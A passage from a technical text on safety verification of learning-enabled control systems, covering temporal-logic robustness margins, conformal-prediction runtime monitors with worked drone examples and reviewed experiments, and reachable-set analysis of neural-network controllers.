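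All these counts and the guarantee use the network's own estimate of safety. Huriot and colleagues state that the method does not certify the backup policy as safe. If the network rates a dangerous state as safe and does so again at the next step, the filter records no error because the two ratings agree, and C does not grow.

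## Robustness margins

A bound C on forecast error is useful for safety only when compared with the amount of error a run can tolerate before it violates its specification. The robustness margin ρ measures that amount. Computing ρ requires a specification written in a formal language, and control researchers often use signal temporal logic.

### Writing requirements over time

The smallest part of a specification is a predicate, a condition on the state at one moment. It has the form $h(X_t) \ge 0$, where the engineer chooses h. For "at least 0.5 m from the obstacle", h is the distance minus 0.5 m. The words "and", "or" and "not" combine predicates, and three more words extend them over time. "Always" requires a condition at every step of an interval, "eventually" requires it at one step or more, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. A delivery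 drone might have to always stay at least 0.5 m from obstacles and eventually, within 60 seconds, come within 0.3 m of the landing pad.

An ordinary check of such a specification gives a yes or no. The margin replaces this with a number, computed using one rule for each word. In the table, φ and ψ are any two requirements, I is the time interval, and t is the step where the check begins.

| Requirement | Margin at step t |
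|---|---|
| predicate | $h(X_t)$ |
| not φ | $-\rho^{\varphi}(t)$ |
| φ and ψ | $\min(\rho^{\varphi}(t), \rho^{\psi}(t))$ |
| φ or ψ | $\max(\rho^{\varphi}(t), \rho^{\psi}(t))$ |
| always φ | $\min_{s \in t+I} \rho^{\varphi}(s)$ |
| eventually φ | $\max_{s \in t+I} \rho^{\varphi}(s)$ |
| φ until ψ | $\max_{s \in t+I} \min\big(\rho^{\psi}(s), \min_{r \in [t,s]} \rho^{\varphi}(r)\big)$ |

The minimum suits "and" and "always" because every part must hold for the whole requirement to hold. The maximum suits "eventually" because the condition needs to hold only once. For "until", the rule takes the smaller of ψ's robustness at each candidate time s and φ's lowest robustness up to s, then selects the largest of these values over all s.

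Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ slightly. Lindemann and colleagues require φ to hold at the moment ψ becomes true, while Zhao and colleagues do not. If a robot must grip a cup until the cup touches the table, only the second definition lets it release the cup at the moment of contact.

### A worked run

A drone makes a four-step run at distances of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0 m from an obstacle. Under "always at least 0.5 m", the predicate has the values 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so

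$$\rho = \min(0.7,\, 0.4,\, 0.2,\, 0.5) = 0.2 \text{ m}.$$

Suppose the drone must also eventually come within 0.3 m of the landing pad. If its distances from the pad are 2.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.25 m, subtracting each from 0.3 m gives −1.7, −1.1, −0.5 and 0.05 m. The largest, 0.05 m, is the margin for this requirement. The margin for both requirements together is min(0.2, 0.05) = 0.05 m, so the landing requirement now determines the result. If the drone had stopped 0.35 m from the pad, ρ would be −0.05 m, although its clearance from the obstacle would be unchanged.

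The sign of ρ shows whether the run satisfies the specification, but a value of zero does not, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) points out. For example, when the measured value is exactly 0.5 m, the requirement "at least 0.5 m" holds and its negation fails, yet both have a margin of zero.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show why a yes-or-no verdict is not enough. They plot two signals under the rule that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both comply, but a little noise would make one of them fail. They define the robustness degree of a run as the largest perturbation that leaves the verdict unchanged. They prove that the margin ρ computed from the specification never overstates this degree, provided that each predicate's value is a distance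 in the state space. Any run that stays closer than ρ to a satisfying run at every step therefore satisfies the specification. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, also developed numerical measures of this kind.

The computed margin can be far too small. For example, the requirement "above 10 m or below 12 m" is true at every altitude, so no altitude error could violate it, but at 11 m the rules give a margin of max(1, 1) = 1 m.

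Fainekos and Pappas also use the margin to draw conclusions about the time between measurements. If the distance to the obstacle never differs from the nearest measurement by more than 0.15 m, a margin of 0.2 m means the drone also kept its clearance between measurements.

### From state error to lost margin

The same reasoning applies when the four distances come from a forecast. Let $\hat X$ be the forecast run and X the true one, and suppose that a unit of state error changes each predicate by at most L:

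$$|h(X_t) - h(\hat X_t)| \le L\,\|X_t - \hat X_t\|.$$

If the largest state error in the run is e, every predicate value is off by at most Le. Minima and maxima do not amplify this. When each number in a list changes by at most Le, no number can fall more than Le below the old minimum, and the number that used to be smallest is still at most Le above it. The minimum therefore moves by at most Le, and the same holds for the maximum. A change of sign leaves the size of an error alone. Applying this rule by rule, from the predicates outward, gives

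$$|\rho(X) - \rho(\hat X)| \le L \max_t \|X_t - \hat X_t\|.$$

If conformal prediction bounds the largest error in a run by C with probability at least 1 − δ, then the true margin is at least $\rho(\hat X) - LC$ with at least that probability. For distance to a fixed obstacle, L is 1. A forecast margin of 0.2 m and C = 0.15 m therefore guarantee a true margin of at least 0.05 m at that probability level. With C = 0.25 m the lower limit is −0.05 m, so the bound doesn't establish whether the true margin is positive. If the obstacle moves and its position is also a forecast, the two position errors add up.

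L depends on how the engineer writes the predicate. In one example, Lindemann and colleagues describe a circular region of radius 3 by the squared distance from its centre minus the squared radius. Near the edge, an error of 0.1 in position changes this predicate by about 0.6. Using the distance minus the radius would give the same yes-or-no results, but the margin would then be a length rather than a squared length.

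The bound can also be loose, because it subtracts the largest error from the smallest margin even if the two occur at different steps. A separate bound for each step gives a tighter result. If $C_t$ is 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 m over the four steps, subtracting each bound from that step's predicate value leaves 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.30 m, so the guaranteed margin is 0.05 m. Subtracting the largest bound from ρ would give a guaranteed margin of zero. A monitor can avoid the conversion by calibrating the error in ρ directly for a run in progress.

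### How much disturbance the loop tolerates

Engineers also use "robustness margin" for the amount of disturbance or model error that a closed loop can tolerate before it violates its specification. This margin is a property of the controller and machine together, whereas ρ describes a single run. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) makes a similar distinction. It uses ρ to measure how well a model with fixed parameters and starting conditions satisfies a requirement, and sensitivity-based robustness to measure the size of the parameter region over which the behaviour stays roughly constant.

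Two controllers can have the same ρ and very different disturbance margins. Suppose that both steer a drone past an obstacle in calm air with ρ = 0.2 m. Each 1 m/s of wind pushes the drone up to 0.05 m off its path under one controller and up to 0.4 m under the other. The loop with the small deviations can take 4 m/s of wind before the clearance is gone, and the other only 0.5 m/s. In general, if a disturbance of size w moves no state by more than gw, the specification holds whenever

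$$w < \frac{\rho}{Lg}.$$

For a learned controller, the hard part is determining g, because a slight gust may change the camera image just enough for the network to pass the obstacle on the other side, leaving the runs with and without the gust metres apart. Simulation can show that a disturbance margin is small but cannot prove that it is large. One violation in a 3 m/s wind puts the margin below 3 m/s, but a thousand safe runs at 2 m/s do not rule out a crash under some other pattern of gusts. Proving a lower bound on the margin requires a worst-case method such as reachability analysis.

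A run can have a large ρ and still violate its requirement if it is slightly delayed. If a drone must reach the pad within 60 seconds and arrives at its exact centre after 59.8 seconds, its distance margin is the full 0.3 m, but a delay of 0.3 seconds would break the requirement. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) therefore uses time robustness, which measures how far a run's events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

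### Planning with a reserve

A planner can also build in the margin beforehand by planning as if the limit were stricter by C, so that an error of up to C doesn't violate the actual limit. Control engineers call this constraint tightening, and Dixit and colleagues used a form of it in their frisbee-dodging planner.

Suppose that a robot at position $x_t$ must keep 0.5 m from a pedestrian at $y_t$ and has only a forecast $\hat y_t$. Write the requirement as $c(x_t, y_t) = \|x_t - y_t\| - 0.5 \ge 0$. The planner enforces $c(x_t, \hat y_t) \ge LC_t$ instead. Whenever the forecast error is at most $C_t$,

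$$c(x_t, y_t) \;\ge\; c(x_t, \hat y_t) - L\,\|y_t - \hat y_t\| \;\ge\; LC_t - LC_t = 0.$$

Here L is 1, so with $C_t$ = 0.3 m the robot keeps 0.8 m from the forecast position. If the bounds hold at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, so does the requirement.

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues illustrate this with an example from *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, in which a mobile robot crosses the paths of three simulated pedestrians. A neural network forecasts the pedestrians' motion over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. The paper used 2,000 calibration runs and split δ = 0.05 evenly over the steps, so each $C_t$ is the fifth-largest of 2,000 scores. The pedestrians stayed within the bounds at every step in 498 of 500 test runs. This is well above the 95% target, as expected, because the union bound is conservative.

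The paper compares two ways of using the bounds. An open-loop planner fixes the whole path at the start and must avoid the large regions around forecasts 20 steps ahead. A closed-loop planner replans after each command, so its guarantee depends only on the one-step-ahead bounds. Over the 500 test runs, the closed-loop planner took a more direct path to the goal, and its average cost, which penalized high speeds, was 367.1, compared with 414 for the open-loop planner.

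A further test put a simulated car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car came too close in 1 of 100 runs. The paper presents this as confirmation of its theorem, but the test departed from the theorem in several ways. Each run had 60 steps, while the bounds allowed for only 30. For each number of steps ahead, the planner used the smallest bound found at any time in the run. The planner could also relax the tightened limit for a penalty, because its model of the car did not match the simulator's. The result is better read as a simple failure count, which gives an upper limit of about 4.7% on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

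The proof also requires that the planner find a path at every step and that the pedestrians walk the same way whatever the robot does. Tightening the clearance constraint by C makes a path harder to find. A robot treated as a point can pass between two pedestrians standing 2 m apart with 0.5 m of clearance only if C is at most 0.5 m. Lindemann and colleagues call it an open problem to ensure in general that a planner with a valid path now will still have one later. Relaxing the constraint keeps the planner running, but the guarantee no longer covers the steps at which the constraint is relaxed.

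The uncertainty may instead lie in the robot's own motion. Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, split the state into a planned part and a deviation caused by random disturbances. A feedback term steers the deviation back towards zero. They use conformal prediction to bound the largest deviation in a run, then shrink the permitted region by that bound. They also shrink the command limits, because the feedback uses part of the available force. If the motors can deliver 5 N and the feedback uses up to 1.2 N, the plan may use only 3.8 N.

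This works because the system is linear, so the deviation doesn't depend on the plan. Engineers can calibrate C once and use it for any plan. With a learned controller or nonlinear dynamics, a faster path may cause larger deviations, and calibration runs on slow paths would then understate C.

For a full specification in signal temporal logic, the planner can tighten each predicate separately, counting it as true only if it holds for every obstacle position within the bound. It can also maximize ρ directly. Lindemann and colleagues note that this gives more robust controllers but takes more computation. Safety filters based on barrier functions can apply a similar margin to each command.

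### What a margin leaves out

ρ is the minimum over all requirements, so it compares quantities in different units. If a drone has 0.2 m of spare clearance and flies 1.5 m/s below its speed limit, ρ is 0.2 and the clearance looks critical. If the engineer measures the clearance in centimetres instead, ρ is 1.5 for the same run and the speed looks critical. Dividing each predicate by a meaningful scale, such as its typical forecast error, makes the values comparable, but choosing the scales is a judgement about which violations matter.

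The margin also depends only on the worst moment. A drone that stays 0.7 m from a wall for a minute has the same ρ as one that comes that close for an instant, although the first has far more time in which a gust could push it into the wall. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) propose measures that take averages into account. A plain average over time would be a poor substitute because it can hide a violation. Distances of 2.0, 2.0, 0.4 and 2.0 m average 1.6 m, which is 1.1 m above the limit, even though the 0.4 m distance is below it.

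A robustness margin covers only the requirements that were written down. A drone can keep well clear of every listed obstacle by flying low over a crowd. Margins for conditional requirements can also mislead. "If the battery is low, land within 30 seconds" means "the battery is not low, or the drone lands within 30 seconds", and the margin of an "or" statement is the larger of the margins of its two parts. A run on a full battery therefore gets a high ρ without testing the landing.

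Large margins in calibration don't by themselves carry over to deployment. Engineers can use −ρ, the negative of the robustness margin, as the nonconformity score. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, a new run from the same distribution then has a margin of at least the fifth-smallest calibration margin with probability 95%. Suppose that margin is 0.3 m and the Lipschitz constant L of ρ is 1. If engineers can show that every deployed run stays within 0.2 m of a matching simulated run, the margin in deployment is at least 0.1 m with the same probability. A larger calibration margin would raise this bound, but it doesn't help if engineers know only that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 0.05. The guarantee then allows violations in up to 10% of runs, whether the fifth-smallest calibration margin is 0.3 m or 30 m.

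## Predicting violations at run time

A monitor cannot compute the robustness margin ρ of a drone's whole run while the drone is still flying, because part of the run has not happened yet. A predictive monitor forecasts the remaining part, computes ρ as if the forecast were correct, and subtracts a bound C on how much the forecast may have overstated ρ.

### From a forecast to a verdict

The engineer chooses a check time t and trains a forecaster on separate runs. To calibrate the monitor, the engineer cuts each of the K calibration runs at step t, forecasts the remaining steps and compares two margins:

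$$R^{(i)} = \rho(\hat X^{(i)}) - \rho(X^{(i)})$$

Here $X^{(i)}$ is the true run, and $\hat X^{(i)}$ is the same run with every state after t replaced by its forecast. The score is positive if the forecast made the run look safer than it was, and negative if the forecast was too pessimistic, since pessimism cannot cause false confidence. Ranking the scores gives C in the usual way.

During a flight, the monitor takes five steps.

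1. Record the states up to step t.
2. Forecast the states from t + 1 to the last step that the specification refers to.
3. Compute the margin $\rho(\hat X)$ of the recorded and forecast states together.
4. Subtract C.
5. If the result is positive, report "satisfied with probability at least 1 − δ". Otherwise, give no verdict.

The second step works only if the specification has time limits. "Eventually land", without a deadline, would need an endless forecast.

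Suppose the predicted margin is 0.4 m and C is 0.3 m. The true margin is then at least 0.1 m with the required probability, and the flight passes. An engineer who expects a shift would use a higher-ranked calibration score, which might raise C to 0.45 m. With the same forecast, the lower limit is then −0.05 m, and the monitor gives no verdict.

With a forecast margin of 0.4 m and a lower limit of −0.05 m, the monitor gives no verdict, which is different from predicting a violation. To predict a violation, it needs an upper limit. The engineer can get one by calibrating the opposite error, $\rho(X) - \rho(\hat X)$, to find a second bound C′. The monitor then predicts a violation only if $\rho(\hat X) + C'$ is negative. If C′ is also 0.3 m, the predicted margin must be below −0.3 m. For any predicted margin between −0.3 m and 0.45 m, the monitor gives no verdict.

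The wording of a pass should make clear that the guarantee limits how often the bound fails among all flights, not how often it fails among those that pass. With δ = 0.05, up to about 500 of 10,000 flights could pass and then violate the specification. That is at most 5.6% of the passes if 9,000 flights pass, but it could be half of them if only 1,000 pass. A monitor that rarely passes a flight can therefore have less reliable passes than one that passes most flights.

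### One bound on the margin or many bounds on its parts

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues introduced a direct and an indirect method in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022). The direct method calibrates the error in ρ itself. It gives a tight bound but outputs only a single number, so the engineer can't see from it what might go wrong. The indirect method first bounds the forecast states, then works out what those bounds imply for ρ.

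Zhao and colleagues developed two versions of the indirect method that allow for distribution shift. In the first, the score is the largest scaled state error in the rest of the run, so C gives a ball around each forecast state that should contain the true state. At each step, the monitor finds the lowest value that each predicate takes in the ball. In the second, the score is the largest scaled amount by which the forecast overstated any predicate at any step, and the monitor subtracts the matching bound from each predicted value.

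Both versions then combine the lower limits using the usual minimum and maximum rules. The specification must not contain negations, because negation flips the sign and turns a lower limit into an upper one. An engineer can easily rewrite the specification without them, for example by replacing "not closer than 0.5 m" with "at least 0.5 m away".

Suppose a drone must keep its clearance and stay below a speed limit for three more steps. The lower limits for those steps are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 for clearance, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 for speed. The combined limit is −0.1, so there is no verdict, but the engineer can see that this is because of the clearance at the second step. The direct method might have passed the same flight with a limit of 0.1.

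The indirect method is looser because its bounds must hold for every requirement at every step, including those that have no effect on ρ. If the forecast is 1 m off while the drone is 20 m from the nearest obstacle, the state error is large but the margin may not change. Balls loosen the bounds further. If the forecast errors are mostly horizontal, a ball wide enough to cover them also allows for a large error in altitude, which could prevent a verdict on an altitude requirement. The version that works with predicates avoids this problem. It is also faster during the flight because it needs only a subtraction, while the other version may have to solve an optimisation problem for each predicate and step.

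An engineer can use the two methods together, taking the verdict from the direct method and the explanation from the indirect one. If both statements must hold in the same run with probability 1 − δ, they have to divide δ between the two methods.

### Tests with a known shift

Zhao and colleagues first tested their monitors on the earlier aircraft example, where the standard deviation of the altitude noise rises from 3 feet in calibration to 3.5 feet in the test. Every run was the same simulated F-16 flight with independent noise added at each step, and the aircraft had to stay at or above 60 feet. The monitor used the flight up to step 100 to forecast the next five steps. In each of 50 repetitions, they drew K = 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs. They set δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.142, the shift they had estimated from the scores.

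The correction, which the direct method needed to reach its 80% target, moves C from the 1,601st to the 1,885th of the 2,000 sorted scores. Zhao and colleagues show coverage as histograms without stating averages, but these can be roughly estimated. If the errors in ρ were normally distributed around zero with these two standard deviations, coverage would be about 76% without the correction and 91% with it. Corrected coverage would exceed the target because the correction allows for the worst shift of size 0.142, and a slight increase in noise lowers coverage far less than that.

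The indirect methods reached 80% even with uncorrected bounds, which happened to be loose enough to compensate for the shift. An engineer can't rely on this, because the bounds may not be loose enough for the next shift.

The second test used a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up a small box, carries it past a human inspector and puts it down at a target. The specification required the box to come near the inspector, stay below a speed limit while near, and reach the target. The shift was the 1 cm change in the box's starting area described earlier. The direct monitor observed 400 steps and forecast the remaining 516. With K = 1,500, δ = 0.2 and an estimated ε of 0.051, the correction moves C from the 1,201st to the 1,278th score. Zhao and colleagues plot the direct method's coverage with and without the correction, but again give no averages. For the indirect methods they used ε = 0.076,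 and coverage was above 80% with and without the correction.

The arm test was easier than real use in two ways. Zhao and colleagues kept only runs in which the arm successfully placed the box, so the test included no failed grasps. For the indirect methods, they also reduced each run from 917 steps to 25 to save computation, so a box that briefly exceeded the speed limit between two of those steps would not have counted as a violation.

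In their 2025 extension, Zhao and colleagues monitor a swarm of drones flying between 14 fixed obstacles. They use spatio-temporal reach and escape logic because signal temporal logic cannot conveniently express requirements about how drones relate to one another. The new logic adds conditions on the network of connections between drones, such as "every drone is always within two links of one that flies above 1.5 m". The margin is still a single number for each drone, so the direct method works as before. For the indirect methods, the score is the largest scaled error over all drones as well as all steps.

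They estimated ε for the swarm in the same way. The drones' reference speed changed by less than 2%, from 6 in calibration to 5.9 in the test. This is a much milder shift than the paper's motivating example of a drone that deliberately misbehaves.

### Checking more than once

Zhao and colleagues state their guarantee for a single check time. A monitor on a real drone would probably check several times a second, and each check is another chance for the bound to fail.

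Suppose the monitor makes 20 checks per flight, each with its own C and δ = 0.05. The probability that at least one bound fails could be as high as 20 × 0.05 = 1, which leaves no guarantee for the series. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 64%. It is probably lower than that, because forecast errors tend to cluster in the same flights, but we can't calculate how much lower from the guarantees for single checks.

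The effect on safety depends on how the system uses the verdicts. Suppose one specification covers the whole flight, so ρ has a single true value. If the drone may continue only while every check passes, a flight that will violate the specification gets through only if all 20 bounds fail. The probability of this is at most 5%, because the first bound alone fails at most 5% of the time. But if the drone commits to a landing as soon as any check passes, a failure of any one of the 20 bounds is enough to let a violation through, and the probability of that can exceed 5%.

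The specification may instead cover only the next few seconds, a window that moves forward with each check. Each check then tests a different margin, and any of them could wrongly pass just before a collision, so requiring every check to pass no longer keeps the total risk at 5%.

One remedy is to calibrate each check with δ/20 = 0.0025. By the union bound, all 20 bounds then hold together with probability at least 95%. This requires at least 399 calibration runs, and the correction for shift works only if ε is below 0.0025. The better remedy is usually the single score per run that already solved this problem for forecasts over many steps:

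$$R = \max_t \frac{\rho(\hat X_{|t}) - \rho(X)}{\sigma_t}$$

The maximum is over all check times, $\hat X_{|t}$ is the run as forecast at check time t, and $\sigma_t$ is the usual size of the error at that check. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true margin is at least $\rho(\hat X_{|t}) - C\sigma_t$ at every check, so the guarantee holds whichever verdict the drone relies on. The minimum K returns to 19, and ε only has to be below 0.05. However, the bound at each check is looser than one calibrated for that check alone. The guarantee also assumes that the verdicts do not change how the drone flies.

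### Predicting violations or flagging unfamiliar inputs

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) run their safety monitor at every step and accept a guarantee that holds only on average over time. They offer the monitor as an alternative to detectors that raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. They argue that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect, because an unfamiliar input often does no harm.

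They illustrate this with a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart had to stay near the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical for 20 steps. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the runs became very unlikely under the distribution of training runs while ρ stayed high, so a detector of unfamiliar runs would have raised alarms even though the pole stayed up. On average, the controller performed well under changes in the pole's mass but worse under stronger gravity and for a certain range of pole lengths.

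The example is a good reason not to treat every unfamiliar input as dangerous, but the violation forecaster is also a trained network and may fail on such inputs too. Lin and colleagues address this in two ways. They adjust C during deployment with the adaptive update, which widens the bound after misses. They also use incremental learning, in which the system saves stretches of a run with large forecast errors, groups similar ones and trains an additional forecaster for each group. At each step, the monitor uses the forecaster whose group best matches the recent states. The original forecaster remains available, so learning about sharp corners does not worsen the forecasts on straight sections.

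The monitor forecasts five steps ahead and raises an alarm if the predicted margin is below C. An alarm therefore means that the monitor cannot confirm safety, the "no verdict" case described above. With their settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the probability that the bound fails, averaged over T steps, is at most 0.1 + 21/T. Their simulated runs with a small racing car last up to 200 steps, and monitoring starts after step 15. If the update restarts with each run, this limit is about 21% for a full run. With fewer than 24 monitored steps, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The update also lags behind the alarm, because it counts a miss when the error of a forecast made five steps ago exceeds the current C, while the alarm depends on the newest forecast, whose error is still unknown.

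In the first experiment, an F1Tenth car steered through corridors 1.5 m wide using 21 laser distance readings. Lin and colleagues removed five of the readings or added noise of up to 1 m. In the second, they trained a race car with one other vehicle on the track and tested it with up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that preceded a violation. Warning time is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, with a maximum of five. Each cell gives recall, precision and warning time, averaged over ten trials.

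| Source of C | F1Tenth, 5 readings missing | F1Tenth, noise up to 1 m | Race car, up to 5 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (forecast only) | 0.48 / 1.00 / 2.9 | 0.79 / 0.97 / 4.0 | 0.82 / 0.71 / 4.2 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 / 3.1 | 0.90 / 0.79 / 4.5 | 0.90 / 0.67 / 4.5 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 / 2.8 | 0.63 / 0.87 / 3.6 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 4.1 |
| Adaptive | 0.56 / 0.92 / 3.1 | 0.96 / 0.61 / 4.8 | 0.97 / 0.54 / 4.9 |
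| Adaptive with incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 / 4.8 | 0.98 / 0.79 / 4.9 | 0.98 / 0.59 / 4.9 |

The full method predicted at least 94% of violations in all three conditions, nearly always with close to the maximum warning time. It also raised many false alarms, about four in ten for the race car. When readings were missing, the adaptive bound alone had no better recall than the ordinary one, and almost all of the gain came from incremental learning. Better forecasts explain much of this benefit. With five other vehicles, the average position error of the race car's forecasts fell from 0.634 to 0.268 after incremental learning, below the 0.332 measured under the original conditions.

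The last row describes a monitor that had already learned from runs in the same changed conditions. The row above it better represents the first runs after a sensor fails, and its recall with missing readings is only 0.56. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the car's state, the map and the obstacles, so the damaged laser readings affected only the controller. On a real car, they could also make the monitor's predictions less accurate.

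The results for robust conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues took from Zhao and colleagues' direct method, are puzzling. With the same forecaster and calibration scores, the correction can only raise C, so the robust bound should trigger every alarm that the ordinary bound does, and its recall should be at least as high. Instead, its recall is lower in every column. Coverage shows the same pattern. For the F1Tenth car under training conditions, it was 92% with the ordinary bound and 41% with the robust one. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference, so this comparison is weak evidence against the robust method.

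Their other objection, that the shifts are too large for a robust bound to exist, is more convincing. They used Zhao and colleagues' procedure to estimate the total variation distance between calibration and deployment scores, and got 0.243 for the noisy F1Tenth car and 0.454 for the race car among five vehicles. Both are far above δ = 0.1, so no robust bound exists at the 90% coverage target. Even the unchanged conditions gave 0.142 and 0.159, although part of this is probably estimation error, as the F1Tenth calibration set had only about 60 runs. The shifts did reduce the ordinary bound's coverage, from 92% to 72% for the noisy F1Tenth car and from 83% to 64% for the race car.

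### Futures with several distinct outcomes

All these monitors produce one limit per check, which may be uninformative when several very different outcomes are possible. A car approaching a junction might turn left, go straight or turn right into a one-way street. The first two outcomes have a large positive margin, and the third has a large negative one. A single interval covering all three outcomes therefore ranges from clearly safe to clearly unsafe.

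In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) compute a separate interval for each outcome. They use a diffusion model, a kind of network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate many possible continuations from the current state. A classifier sorts these by outcome. For each outcome, the monitor takes the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile of ρ and corrects it with conformalized quantile regression, using only calibration runs that had that outcome, so the guarantee holds for each outcome separately.

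They tested the method on simulated tasks with δ = 0.1. The table compares the average width of a single interval with the total width of the separate intervals when the classifier always identifies the outcome correctly.

| Task | Single interval | Separate intervals | Coverage for each outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
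| Junction, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Junction, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Robot in a room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

Separate intervals were about half as wide in three of the five tasks. At the junction where right turns were forbidden, they always identified the right turn as the unsafe choice. They did not help when the rule was to keep a distance from another car, probably because all three outcomes were safe and had overlapping margins. Coverage was below 87% for two of the outcomes, although Cairoli and colleagues say that it always met the target.

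The infinite width in the last task comes from two paths that the robot rarely took. Each path needs its own calibration runs, at least nine for δ = 0.1, and the forecaster must also generate enough examples of it. With an infinite interval, the engineer can at least see that the evidence for that path is missing. A single interval for all paths would have hidden this because most runs followed the more common ones.

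Separate intervals are most useful when the monitored car can choose the outcome, because its planner can then avoid unsafe outcomes. If the outcome depends on someone else, such as a pedestrian who may or may not cross, the planner has to allow for all the predicted outcomes.

The method assumes exchangeable runs and does not correct for shift, but calibrating by outcome protects against changes in how often each outcome occurs. The guarantee for right turns still holds if more cars turn right at the new site than in the calibration data, but not if the way they turn changes. Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge that a new road user entering the scene is a shift, and they recalibrate with simulated behaviour for that road user, so the reliability of the new intervals depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

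## Reachable sets for learned controllers

Reachability analysis is usually done before take-off and covers all flights at once, whereas a runtime monitor checks one flight while it is under way. For each time step, the analysis computes a set that contains every state the drone could be in. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, no flight that fits the model can hit one.

### Passing a set through the loop

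The closed loop can be written as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) + w_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the command from the network π, f describes the machine's dynamics, and $w_t$ is a disturbance from a known set W. The analysis starts from a set $S_0$ of possible starting states and repeats three operations.

1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set. This gives a set $A_t$ that contains π(x) for every x in $S_t$.
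2. Pass the states and commands through the dynamics and add every disturbance in W. This gives $S_{t+1}$, which contains every possible next state.
3. Check whether $S_{t+1}$ overlaps the unsafe region, then return to the first operation.

Together, the sets $S_0, \ldots, S_T$ form the flowpipe.

For a simple case, let x be a drone's distance in metres to one side of its planned path. The controller removes a tenth of this distance at each step, and the wind adds a push w:

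$$x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$$

If $|w|$ is at most 0.1 and $|x_t|$ is at most $b_t$, then $|x_{t+1}|$ is at most $0.9b_t + 0.1$. A drone that starts on the path is within 0.65 m of it after ten steps. Over time, the bound approaches 1 m, the solution of $b = 0.9b + 0.1$. If $|w|$ can be as large as 0.2, the bound approaches 2 m.

Suppose a wall stands 1.5 m from the path. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the analysis proves that the drone never reaches it. If the wind at the real site pushes steadily with w = 0.2, the drone hits the wall at step 14. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the disturbances the engineer modeled. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) makes this a formal assumption by taking W as known.

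The 1 m worst-case bound cannot be reduced, because a steady push of 0.1 brings the drone's distance from the path arbitrarily close to 1 m. Most flights stay much closer to the path. If the pushes are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.13 m. So even an exact worst-case bound can be much larger than the usual distance.

### Why computed sets grow too large

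With a neural network in the loop, the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess grows with each step. To see how this happens in the drone example, suppose there is no wind, the dynamics are $x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t$, and the network has learned the command $a_t = -0.1x_t$. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.9 and 0.9 after one step.

An analysis that stores only the range of each quantity loses the fact that the command always opposes the error. With x between −1 and 1 and a between −0.1 and 0.1, it bounds their sum between −1.1 and 1.1. After ten steps, its bound is 2.59 m, while the true bound is 0.35 m. The analysis therefore suggests that the drone may drift away, even though the controller is stable.

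Star sets keep the link between state and command. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, define a star set by a centre c, basis vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ and a condition P on the coefficients:

$$\{c + \mu_1 v_1 + \cdots + \mu_m v_m : P(\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_m) \text{ holds}\}$$

In the example, the state is μ and the command is −0.1μ, with μ between −1 and 1. Because both use the same μ, their sum is exactly 0.9μ. A linear layer of a network only changes the centre and the basis vectors, so it adds no error either.

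Nonlinear units make a network's reachable set hard to compute. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, an exact method splits the set in two at z = 0 and tracks both pieces. Twenty such units could produce about a million pieces. A faster method keeps the set whole and encloses the ReLU's graph over this range in a triangle. At z = 0, the triangle allows outputs of up to 0.67, although the true output is 0. Engineers can reduce this error by cutting the starting set into small parts and analysing each separately, because fewer units then have inputs that could be either positive or negative.

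Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error, suit networks with smooth units. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x equals x − x³/6 with an error of at most 0.00026. The polynomial tracks dependence on the starting state, but the error interval does not. Each layer and each time step adds to this interval, and it eventually grows like the ranges in the drone example. When the interval becomes a large part of the total range, the verification tool Verisig uses shrink-wrapping, which replaces the model with a new one that covers the same range and has no error interval. This replacement can itself enlarge the set.

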